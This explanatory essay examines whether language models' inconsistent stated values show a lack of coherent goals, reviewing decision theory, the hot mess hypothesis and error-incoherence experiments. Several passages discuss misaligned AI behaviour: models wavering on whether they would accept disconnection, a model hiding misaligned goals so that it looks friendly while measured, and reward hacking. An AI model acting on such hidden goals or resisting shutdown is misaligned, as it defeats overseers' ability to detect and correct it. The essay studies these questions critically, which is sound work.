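# What inconsistent values in language models show about coherent agency and AI risk

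## What coherence means and what inconsistency is supposed to show

Value inconsistency in a language model is a measured difference in the values the model expresses when something else changes. The change may be one that should not matter, such as the wording of a question, the order of the options or random sampling, or one that may or may not matter, such as the setting. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, learn to continue text from very large collections of it, and developers train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A user who asks a model whether honesty matters more than kindness, or whether it would object to being shut down, may get different answers on different days.

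An older argument about AI risk holds that the danger comes from an advanced system that pursues a wrong goal competently and consistently. A model that gives different answers to the same question seems unlikely to be such a system, but whether that is right depends on what the varying answers are evidence of.

### Where the variation comes from

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software around the model then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two outcomes by answering with the single letter A or B. The outcomes came from a list that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. If a model gives the letter A a probability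 of 0.7, ten runs will yield about seven As and three Bs, even though the model itself doesn't change between runs.

Engineers can remove most of this randomness with a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature zero, the software takes the most probable token every time. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran their trials at this setting. It makes the answers more repeatable, but it also makes a slight preference look like a firm one, because a model that leans 51 to 49 towards A answers A every time, just as a model that leans 99 to 1 does.

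Many current models write out reasoning before their final answer, and the probabilities of later tokens depend on the tokens already written. One different word early in the reasoning can therefore lead to a different final answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) includes transcripts in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 responds differently in nearly every sample to the same question about disconnection.

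The other sources of variation all change the input. Rewording a question usually changes the model's probabilities slightly, and sometimes a lot. Option order matters because a model can favour whichever option comes first or is labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask each question in both orders and pool the answers. Pooling cancels this bias but can also hide it, because a model that always picks the first option ends up choosing each option 50 per cent of the time, the same as a model with no bias and no preference.

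Translating a question can also shift a model's answers, since the model learned Arabic and English largely from different writers with different opinions. Instructions usually have a larger effect. The company that deploys a model typically tells it, in a text placed before the conversation, that it is a tutor, a coding tool or a companion, and everything the model writes afterwards depends partly on that text. Instructions can also bring out a persona, a recognisable character with its own traits and values. A model told to speak as a hospice nurse will rank profit and kindness differently from the same model told to speak as a corporate raider.

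The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same through all of this. Anything lasting about its values must lie in how it maps inputs to probabilities, and a single answer is one sample from the probabilities for one input.

### Preferences, dispositions and coherent agents

Roughly, to prefer A to B is to consider A more desirable or more worth choosing than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a dispute over what preferences are. Many economists hold that a preference is just a person's choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers regard it as a judgement that explains those choices.

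Whether preferences are dispositions to choose or judgements matters considerably for language models. If they are dispositions, any model that has to answer A or B and does so has a preference by definition. If they are judgements, the model may pick a letter without having made one, just as a person calling a coin toss names a side without judging it more likely.

A disposition is a standing tendency to choose or act in a certain way in given circumstances, even when a particular answer doesn't show it, just as a wine glass is fragile while it sits safely in a cupboard. Dispositions can be conditional, as with a waiter who is charming to customers and curt in the kitchen. They can also be probabilistic. A model that consistently answers A in 70 per cent of runs has a stable disposition to do so. But a stable disposition is not enough to show that a system has values, since a bent coin has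 one too. Attributing values to a system is useful only if its dispositions are related, so that what it favours in one choice helps to predict what it will favour in another with the same thing at stake.

A system is a coherent agent if one stable set of goals explains and predicts its choices across situations. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked colleagues to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by coherence. One of his explanations of the term was how well a single fixed utility function (a scoring of outcomes) could explain the entity's behaviour.

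Coherence in this sense doesn't require reasonable values. Ajayi and colleagues separate the two and hold that trust requires both. An agent could choose acceptably in every case and still be impossible to rely on, if no choice gave any hint of the next. A consistent fanatic is predictable but has unreasonable values. Coherence also differs from repeatability. Hägele and colleagues measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. A calculator with one faulty circuit scores zero on that measure because it makes the same mistake every time, even though it has no goals.

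### Completeness, transitivity and utility

Decision theorists define coherent preferences precisely using two conditions. A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

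Completeness means that the agent has a view on every pair of options. Transitivity rules out preference cycles, such as preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If the number of options is finite, preferences that meet both conditions have a utility function, a rule u that gives each option a number such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Any preferences that have a utility function must also meet both conditions. The fruit cycle, for example, would require u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

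These numbers show only the order of preference. For an agent that prefers apple to banana and banana to cherry, the scores 3, 2, 1 work as well as 100, 7, 0. Theorists use lotteries to measure how much better one thing is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then find the gamble between those two cities that this person likes exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that gamble is a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This is the gamble's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

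Agents that rank all gambles this way are expected utility maximisers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences have this form if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing the same third prize into two gambles does not reverse the agent's preference between them. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

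Completeness is the more doubtful of the two basic conditions as a demand of reason. Many philosophers think a sensible person need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. They ask only that someone could fill the gaps in the person's rankings without creating a contradiction. Gaps are hard to recognise in a language model, because a 50–50 split of answers might mean indifference or might mean no view. In principle, slightly improving one option would distinguish the two, because an agent that was exactly indifferent should then choose that option every time, while an agent with no view may go on splitting its answers.

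### What is wrong with a cycle

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades after which an agent with such preferences has less money but is otherwise back where it started. Suppose the fruit-lover with the cycle has an apple and 10 units of money, and would pay more than 1 unit to swap any fruit for a preferred one. A trader makes three offers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Pays | Money left |
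|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | cherry | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | cherry | banana | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | banana | apple | 1 | 7 |

Each trade swaps a fruit for one the agent likes better. At the end, the agent has its original apple and 3 units less, and the trader can start again. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson retells the original 1955 example, in which a dean gets a new recruit to switch between three contracts (full professor at $5,000, assistant professor at $6,000, associate professor at $5,500), charging $20 for each switch. After three switches, the recruit is back to the first contract and has lost $60.

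An agent that looks ahead can avoid this version. It foresees that once it has the banana it will pay for the apple, so accepting the second trade would leave it with an apple and 7 units. It prefers to keep the cherry and 9 units, since it likes the cherry more than the apple and would also have more money. It therefore makes the first trade and refuses the second, ending up with a cherry for 1 unit, a trade it considers good. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, but constructs other sequences of trades that exploit agents with foresight too. In most experiments, language models couldn't use foresight anyway, because each question is asked in a new conversation, with no record of earlier trades and no notice of later ones.

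A cycle in a model's answers, however, is weaker evidence of incoherence than a cycle in an agent's preferences, because random errors can produce cyclic answers even when the underlying ranking has no cycle. A model might rank A over B over C but give the opposite answer one time in ten, independently for each pair. Its three answers form a cycle if only the A–C answer is wrong (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081) or if only the other two are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009), so about 9 per cent of its triples look cyclic. If every answer were a coin flip, the figure would be 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

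### The verdict depends on the description

Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea at breakfast but tea over coffee at bedtime, because she wants to sleep. Her choices are inconsistent only if the options are defined as "coffee" and "tea", without the time of day. Similarly, a language model may soften a hard truth in a companion app but state it flatly when reviewing code. Choosing A in one setting and B in another is inconsistent only if the setting should not matter, and the formal conditions don't specify whether it should.

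The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity with an argument about how options are described, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with cars. A buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks, and the resulting preferences form a cycle. Broome would reply that this doesn't refute transitivity. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of that option should include the difference, and if it doesn't, it shouldn't change the ranking.

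It is rather too easy to make cyclic preferences look coherent by redescribing the options. Suppose an agent chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. If each option includes its alternative, as in "an apple when the alternative was a banana", the three choices involve six different options. Scoring the three chosen options 1 and the three rejected options 0 then fits every choice without a cycle. Under this description, the agent likes getting apples instead of bananas, bananas instead of cherries, and cherries instead of apples, and is willing to pay for trades that leave it with the fruit it started with.

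In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah shows that any agent's behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be the agent's entire history so far, and let U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does then maximises U. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises expected utility for a suitable U and no trader can exploit it, but it is hard to say that it wants anything. The construction also covers language models, even one that chooses between A and B at random, if the history includes the random seed (the number that determines the sampling).

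Coherence seems to be a stricter requirement if utility can depend only on snapshots of the world, not on how they came about. The money-pump victim made three choices that led from an apple and 10 units of money to an apple and 7, so transitivity ranks the second snapshot above the first. That is a contradiction only if the victim prefers having more money, and Gustafsson notes that freely losing money isn't irrational for someone who doesn't. Shah points out that nobody has shown that an AI system must have a utility function over snapshots, and that snapshots leave out things people care about. For example, a snapshot need not show whether a promise was broken.

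Shah concluded that coherence theorems alone cannot show that an intelligent system will have goals. A 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that pressure towards coherence still moves systems towards having goals.

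If a suitable description makes any behaviour coherent, then claiming that a language model has a utility function, or that it contradicts itself, means nothing until somebody has fixed what counts as the same option. Either claim gets its content from the predictions it makes. Shah's U is a list of what the agent does, with a 1 beside each entry, so it can't predict a choice that is not yet on the list. A goal such as "keep patients alive" is much shorter than the list and covers cases nobody has tried. Ajayi and colleagues take this approach when they remark that utility representations are easy to construct and ask whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases.

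If a model's answer changes with the random seed, or with whether an outcome is labeled A or B, that is inconsistency, because no sensible goal refers to either. The same is usually true of rewording, though "Would you let him die?" and "Would you respect his refusal of treatment?" may describe the same act and still be different questions. A change of language shouldn't matter either, unless it gives the model information about the user. Changes of setting and persona are harder to classify, and much of the disagreement over whether models have coherent values is about whether different answers in these cases count as inconsistency.

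### The inference under test

Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence, here the hot mess hypothesis. If he is right, advanced AI would more often fail erratically, like an industrial accident, than by pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about current models from those models' errors.

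Applied to values, the thought becomes a chain of four steps:

1. A model's answers about what it values vary with sampling, wording and setting.
2. So no stable values lie behind the answers.
3. So the system has no coherent goals.
4. So the risk that it will pursue a wrong goal with determination is lower.

This chain of inferences is a reconstruction. Sohl-Dickstein argues from behaviour in general, without an intermediate step about values, although he cites language models' sensitivity to phrasing, sampling and random seed as a reason to doubt that they pursue hidden goals. Separating the steps is useful because each inference can fail while the others hold.

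Concluding that a model lacks values because its answers vary ignores the possibility that the test is unreliable. Bathroom scales on a thick carpet, for example, may show a different figure each morning even when the person's weight hasn't changed. Concluding that a model lacks goals because it lacks values is also weak, because a system can have a goal for the length of a task without having any lasting values. A chess program chooses every move to help it win, though nothing in it represents whether chess is worth playing.

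As for the last step, determined pursuit of a goal requires coherence only for the duration of the plan and in the setting where it is carried out, not the same goal in every conversation. Sohl-Dickstein raises a further difficulty for his own conclusion. The capability a system can apply to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, and this product can grow while the fraction shrinks. In made-up units, a system with capability 10 that applies half of it coherently brings 5 to its goal, while a system with capability 100 that applies one fifth brings 20.

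### Three readings of the same answers

Researchers who agree that the answers vary can still disagree about why, and the possible explanations fall under three readings.

The noisy-expression reading is that the model has stable dispositions and its answers are inconsistent because of sampling, wording or the test. It accepts that answers vary but rejects the next step in the argument, that the model has "no stable values". Mazeika and colleagues build this reading into their method, which gives each outcome a score that fluctuates randomly around a fixed average. The reading is attractive because people are inconsistent too, and we don't conclude that a shopper who wavers has no tastes. But any set of answers has an average, so finding one doesn't show that a stable disposition exists. The averages support this reading only if they predict answers that weren't used to calculate them.

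On the context-dependent reading, a model has stable values within a setting or persona, but those values differ between settings. Here too, inconsistency doesn't show that the model has no stable values, though it does imply that the model as a whole lacks a single set of them. It also implies that no single goal guides everything the system does, but not that the system has no coherent goals anywhere. This weakens the conclusion about risk, because a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal as a coding tool can still harm the people whose code it writes, even if it behaves differently as a companion.

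On the no-stable-values reading, the model puts its answers together afresh each time, with no lasting values behind them. This is the only reading that supports the step from varying answers to missing values. It doesn't establish the rest of the argument, because goals might still come from a user's instructions or from training on long tasks, as they do for the chess program. Ajayi and colleagues report a view of this kind, on which language models are random text generators with no evaluative core, superpositions of billions of possible characters with no one stable identity. The second part of that description could be true without the first. If a character stays consistent once a conversation has called it up, the picture of many characters fits the context-dependent reading just as well.

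A single figure for inconsistency is not enough to distinguish between the three. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 60 per cent of a thousand trials, spread evenly over five settings. It may choose A about 60 per cent of the time in every setting, however the question is worded, as we would expect from a slight preference with heavy noise. It may instead choose A every time in three settings and B every time in the other two. Or the result may depend on the particular wordings used, and new wordings with the same meaning might lower the figure to 35 per cent.

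## Expert rankings and error measurements behind the hot mess hypothesis

The first evidence for the hot mess hypothesis was a small opinion survey. Three years later, a team that included the survey's author followed up by measuring language models' errors.

### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, one of whom had also written the list of organisms, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein sensibly kept the two groups of raters separate, shuffled the starting order for each rater, and didn't tell them what he expected to find.

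He averaged the ranks and plotted intelligence against coherence. Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Comparisons across categories are harder to interpret. Raters judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence, and at least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human, for lack of a better way to compare them.

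The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed sharply about coherence, the quality in dispute. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend is larger than the standard errors, but the six raters may not have been ranking the same thing. His instructions put the question in three ways: whether a single utility function explains the entity's behaviour, whether the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from undermining itself. A reader commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique by the forum writer RobertM, pointed out that an entity can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Someone with a job, a choir and an allotment does worse on the first two than a thermostat, which does one simple thing, but she isn't undermining herself. The survey may therefore show only that more intelligent entities pursue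 more complicated goals.

Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a related worry, that people may call behaviour incoherent because they don't understand it. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so, because it is smarter and an observer can make sense of less of what it does. This would produce the downward slope in every category even if real coherence didn't change with intelligence. He called the survey a pilot and suggested replacing opinions with objective measures, such as how much a model's performance varies with small changes in the task or the random seed. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his arguments as reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions, which seems right for the survey on its own.

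The later measurements are based on an idea in a footnote to the survey. An AI system can depart from what people want by erring consistently in one direction or by erring in varying directions, and the hot mess hypothesis predicts that the second kind of error will dominate in very intelligent systems.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians call the steady lean bias and the scatter variance. If an answer is a number, its average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

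error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their average. Hägele and colleagues measure error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error. This ratio reaches 1 when the mistakes cancel out on average.

Statisticians often use this split to estimate how much retraining a model would change its predictions. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the trained model fixed and sample its answers repeatedly. In some experiments, they also change the worked examples that come before the question.

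A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code behaves as it should. Suppose a model writes the code 30 times, and the code passes the test 27 times. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.9 and the target is 1. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The error is their sum, 0.10, so error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90 per cent. If the code had passed only 3 times, the squared bias would be 0.81, the variance would still be 0.09, and error-incoherence would be 10 per cent.

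On a single pass-or-fail item with success rate p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, therefore equals the success rate p.

Error-incoherence is more informative over many items, because items with more error carry more weight. A model that always passes 95 tests and always fails the other 5 has an error-incoherence of zero, while a model that passes each of 100 tests half the time scores 50 per cent. The figure for a whole benchmark therefore indicates whether the errors come from a few items the model always fails or from many it sometimes fails.

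Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. All of these models date from the summer of 2025 or earlier. They also trained small models for one experiment.

| Task | What the model does | What counts as right | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | the answer key | 30 per question |
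| MMLU | answers multiple-choice questions from many subjects | the answer key | 30 per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs 500 real software problems | unit tests | 30 per problem |
| Model-written evaluations | answers questions about its own wishes, such as whether it would accept disconnection | the answer labelled safe (the open-ended version has none) | 30 per question |
| Synthetic optimiser | predicts steps towards the lowest point of a function | the lowest point | 4,096 starting points |

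On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts consist of three samples for each of ten sets of worked examples. The team checked that estimates for a whole benchmark stabilize at around 30 samples, though estimates for individual questions may not. It also asked the leading models for a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so that their answers could express uncertainty. The main results use a version of the split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The squared-error version gives the same broad pattern.

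### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, on every task and for every model tested. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Bias and variance both grew on questions that drew longer reasoning, but variance grew faster.

An obvious alternative explanation is that hard questions produce both long reasoning and unsteady answers. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* objects that the main experiment, which groups questions by their average number of reasoning tokens, leaves the paper's conclusion underdetermined. A second comparison partly meets this objection. For each question, the team split the attempts at the median length. The longer half had about the same accuracy as the shorter half but much higher error-incoherence. Question difficulty can't explain that difference, because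 both halves are attempts at the same question.

Length could still be an effect of incoherence, since a model that wavers between two answers will write more. To test this, the team varied the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that controls how much room a model has to reason. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The test is imperfect because the companies don't publish how these budgets work, and the team suspects that extra room helps models backtrack and correct themselves. Still, the results don't support the idea that more reasoning in itself makes errors more erratic.

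### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To measure the effect of size, the team compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter version reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the questions with short reasoning, but higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions, where reasoning was longest. Squared bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error there even though both had shrunk.

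Results on GPQA were similar. Google's Gemma 3 family also showed a rise on the hardest MMLU questions, while Meta's Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

RobertM thinks Qwen3's upward slopes look like noise. He notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence falls with size in four of the five groups and rises only slightly in the fifth. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, which fits these results.

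The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions may not mean much either, because the calculation assumes that every answer key is correct. If a few keys are wrong, a strong model that always gives the true answer to those questions will be scored as making consistent errors. As models improve and make fewer real mistakes, these spurious errors become a larger share of the total, so error-incoherence falls even if the models are no more coherent. The published figures don't separate this effect from a real gain in coherence.

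### The synthetic optimiser

The experiment closest to the question of goals used models that the team trained from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest value of some function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. The function describes a four-dimensional bowl that curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A hand-written program generated 20,000 paths down the bowl, using steps of fixed length. The team then trained transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step from the current position, writing the numbers out digit by digit. In the test, each model started from 4,096 different points and took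 2,048 steps from each, following its own predictions.

As models get larger, their bias falls much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. If this held for ordinary language models, a capable system would be more likely to make mistakes pursuing the right goal than to pursue a wrong one competently.

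Carrying it over raises two difficulties. RobertM observes that the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability. They lose the path and stall instead of heading for some other point, so their bias is a poor stand-in for a wrong goal. The variance also has a different source than in the other experiments, where it comes from repeated attempts at the same question. Here the models ran at temperature zero, so the variance has to come from the different starting points.

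### Whether optimisers are rare

Hägele and colleagues didn't test why errors become less consistent, but they suggest two possible reasons. One is based on the fact that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state and a rule determine what comes next. They argue that, among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed loss (a score to minimise) have measure zero. This means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one of them, just as a random point on a line has zero probability of being exactly halfway along.

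Suppose, for example, that the state is two numbers, x and y, where x changes at the rate −(px + qy) and y at the rate −(rx + sy). This system follows the steepest way down some function only if q and r are equal, which almost never happens when the four coefficients are chosen at random. With 100 numbers in the state, 4,950 such equalities must hold.

But the argument depends on a strict definition of an optimiser. Set p, q and s to 1 and r to −1. Since q and r differ, the system isn't following the steepest descent of any function. Yet x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, changes at the rate −2(x² + y²), so the system spirals inwards, always getting closer to the origin. This remains true after small changes to the four numbers. Systems that make steady progress towards a target are therefore quite common within this family, and such progress is enough to make a badly chosen target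 dangerous.

The random draw is also the wrong comparison. As RobertM argues in a good reply he had Claude Opus 4.5 write, systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, but training finds them because it is a directed search.

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The exponential might arise because checking ten positions along each of n dimensions means checking 10ⁿ positions. But chess players also face more positions than anyone could check, and they cope by learning patterns that cover many positions. This leaves the more modest claim that AI systems won't become coherent optimisers without considerable effort. RobertM replies that AI companies are making that effort.

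The other, more persuasive consideration is that small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and an agent often can't undo what it has done. The team showed the value of correction through ensembling, which means averaging several answers to the same question. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. For example, if the squared bias is 0.10 and the variance is 0.30, error-incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging ten answers from the same model cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to about 23 per cent.

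Averaging several outputs turns an erratic model into a consistent system, though that system may be consistently wrong. As Hägele and colleagues recognise, averaging isn't always possible. For example, an agent can't average ten versions of an email it has already sent.

### What a share of error leaves out

Compare two imaginary models.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
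|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

Model B is better than A in both respects, with one thirtieth of the squared bias and less than half the variance, but it counts as more than three times as incoherent. RobertM makes this objection with more extreme numbers. With a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, error-incoherence is above 99.9 per cent, and he asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals against his interests.

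The 80 per cent share of inconsistent error shouldn't reassure us, because it doesn't measure how much consistent error remains or where it lies. Model B's squared bias of 0.01 could come from failing every time on one item in every hundred, and that item could be the one where the model has a chance to copy a password it shouldn't.

Hägele and colleagues chose to measure a share so that they could separate the kind of error from the amount. David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's critique, gives the best argument for why the kind matters. A very capable system with a wrong goal would usually work out the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. If capable models' failures are mostly inconsistent, that is some evidence against the fear that models will become good at achieving things before they learn what they ought to achieve. The argument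 is sound, but only if the tests would reveal a wrong goal. RobertM replies that a model hiding its goals would look friendly and inconsistent for as long as anyone was measuring it.

Variation isn't always error either. Another commenter notes that the best strategy in some games is to randomise. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move a third of the time is following a stable policy, but most of their choices would count as noise if they were measured against a single right move.

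Hägele and colleagues identify the most serious limit themselves. They divide bias into two parts, the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They expect it to dominate the error when developers specify the objective badly, because the variance and the first part of the bias should both go to zero as models become more capable.

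Suppose all of Model B's squared bias comes from a badly specified objective. If further training cuts the variance from 0.04 to 0.001 and leaves the bias unchanged, error-incoherence drops from 80 per cent to about 9. The model is now more reliable, but nearly all of its remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective. This is why the team recommends more work on wrongly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

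The measure's name also drew criticism. Hägele and colleagues called it simply "incoherence" in their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and wrote that models themselves become more incoherent the longer they reason. RobertM complained that readers would take the word in its everyday sense. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, that other kinds of coherence also matter for alignment, and that some of the writing overstated the implications.

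The current version uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" and says that the models' *failures* become more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues also revised the blog post, changing "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence" and adding a paragraph on limitations. In the paper's abstract, however, they still predict that future AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

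### How far the results bear on values

Most of these tasks have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. A student who answers the same physics question differently on different days is unsure of the physics, but we wouldn't conclude that she lacks goals. Variation on GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench is likewise evidence about a model's knowledge and skill. It is evidence about the model's goals only if they become inconsistent in the same way as its answers.

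The model-written evaluations come closer, since they include questions about topics such as self-preservation and whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. In the multiple-choice version, bias means distance from the answer that the question writers labelled safe. On a single question with two options and squared error, a model that gives the safe answer 90 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent, while one that gives the unsafe answer 90 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 10 per cent. The two models' dispositions are equally strong and predictable, so error-incoherence doesn't measure how stable either one is.

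The evidence is also patchier for these questions than for the science questions. Results varied between question sets, and the team plotted separate results only for the sets with noticeable trends. The transcripts in which Sonnet 4 keeps changing its answer about disconnection come from a question with one of the highest variances in the dataset.

For the open-ended version, the team removed the answer options and had no right answer to measure against. It turned each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the spread of the 30 embeddings for each question. With a few exceptions, the spread grew as the reasoning got longer. This is the paper's most direct evidence about unstable answers on values, but it covers only variance, and embeddings also reflect differences in phrasing and emphasis. For example, "I would accept being switched off"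 and "I have no objection to a shutdown" express much the same attitude, but their different wording would still add to the spread.

Low variance would also be hard to interpret. *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* notes that a looser prompt sometimes makes a model's behaviour more stable, because the model falls back on generic behaviour. A model that repeated a stock disclaimer that an AI has no wishes would score very well on consistency, but its answers would show little about its dispositions.

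The experiments also don't isolate the sources of variation that matter for choosing between the three readings. On the safety questions, the team resampled answers to the same wording, so these results can't show whether a model is consistent within one setting but different in another. On GPQA and MMLU, the main measure combines variation from random sampling with variation from changing the worked examples.

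*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test to distinguish three kinds of failure. A model may lose track of important information it read early in a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information it needs and still choose badly. The test repeats the important information just before the decision and, separately, gives the model a way to ask for more. Only failures that persist under both changes would count as faults in the model's values. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but it reports no experiment. If the prediction is right, much of the inconsistency would fit the noisy-expression reading, in which a stable disposition fails to show because the model has lost track of the facts that would trigger it.

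## Experiments that change the wording, the frame or the setting

Asking a model the same question again shows how much its answer depends on chance. Testing whether the answer also depends on the wording or the setting takes a series of comparisons, because some answers would change even if both stayed the same.

### How the comparison works

Suppose a model picks option A over option B in 90 per cent of runs. Two runs of the same question will then give different answers 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If a researcher rewords the question and 18 per cent of the answers flip, the rewording has had no effect. Researchers therefore first need to repeat the question unchanged and count the flips to find the noise floor, the rate at which answers change by chance.

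Next, researchers paraphrase the question. If the paraphrase keeps the meaning, any flips above the noise floor come from the wording. Researchers then change something larger, such as the language, the frame (which aspects of the same facts the text emphasises) or the deployment context (the role, instructions and setting in which someone uses the model).

The three readings predict different results. On the noisy-expression reading, none of these changes should move a model's answers far in a consistent direction. On the context-dependent reading, a paraphrase should have little effect, while a new setting should cause a large, repeatable shift. On the no-stable-values reading, a paraphrase should affect the answers about as much as any other change to the text.

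However, stable answers alone prove little. A model that always chose the option that mentioned surgery would pass a retest and most paraphrase tests. A good experiment therefore includes a change that should alter the answer, such as reversing what the patient wants.

Researchers also need to measure the noise floor on the questions they care about. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models' answers vary around a stable core of values. As evidence of the variation, they cite a task of predicting which emoji went with a tweet, on which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over half of the queries across five runs, even at a low temperature. But a model can be unsure about emojis without being unsure about its values.

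The format of the answer matters too, and two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about how much. Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, according to Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*. Röttger and colleagues found that answers to political questions varied between the two formats, as Nair and Wang (2025) report in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*

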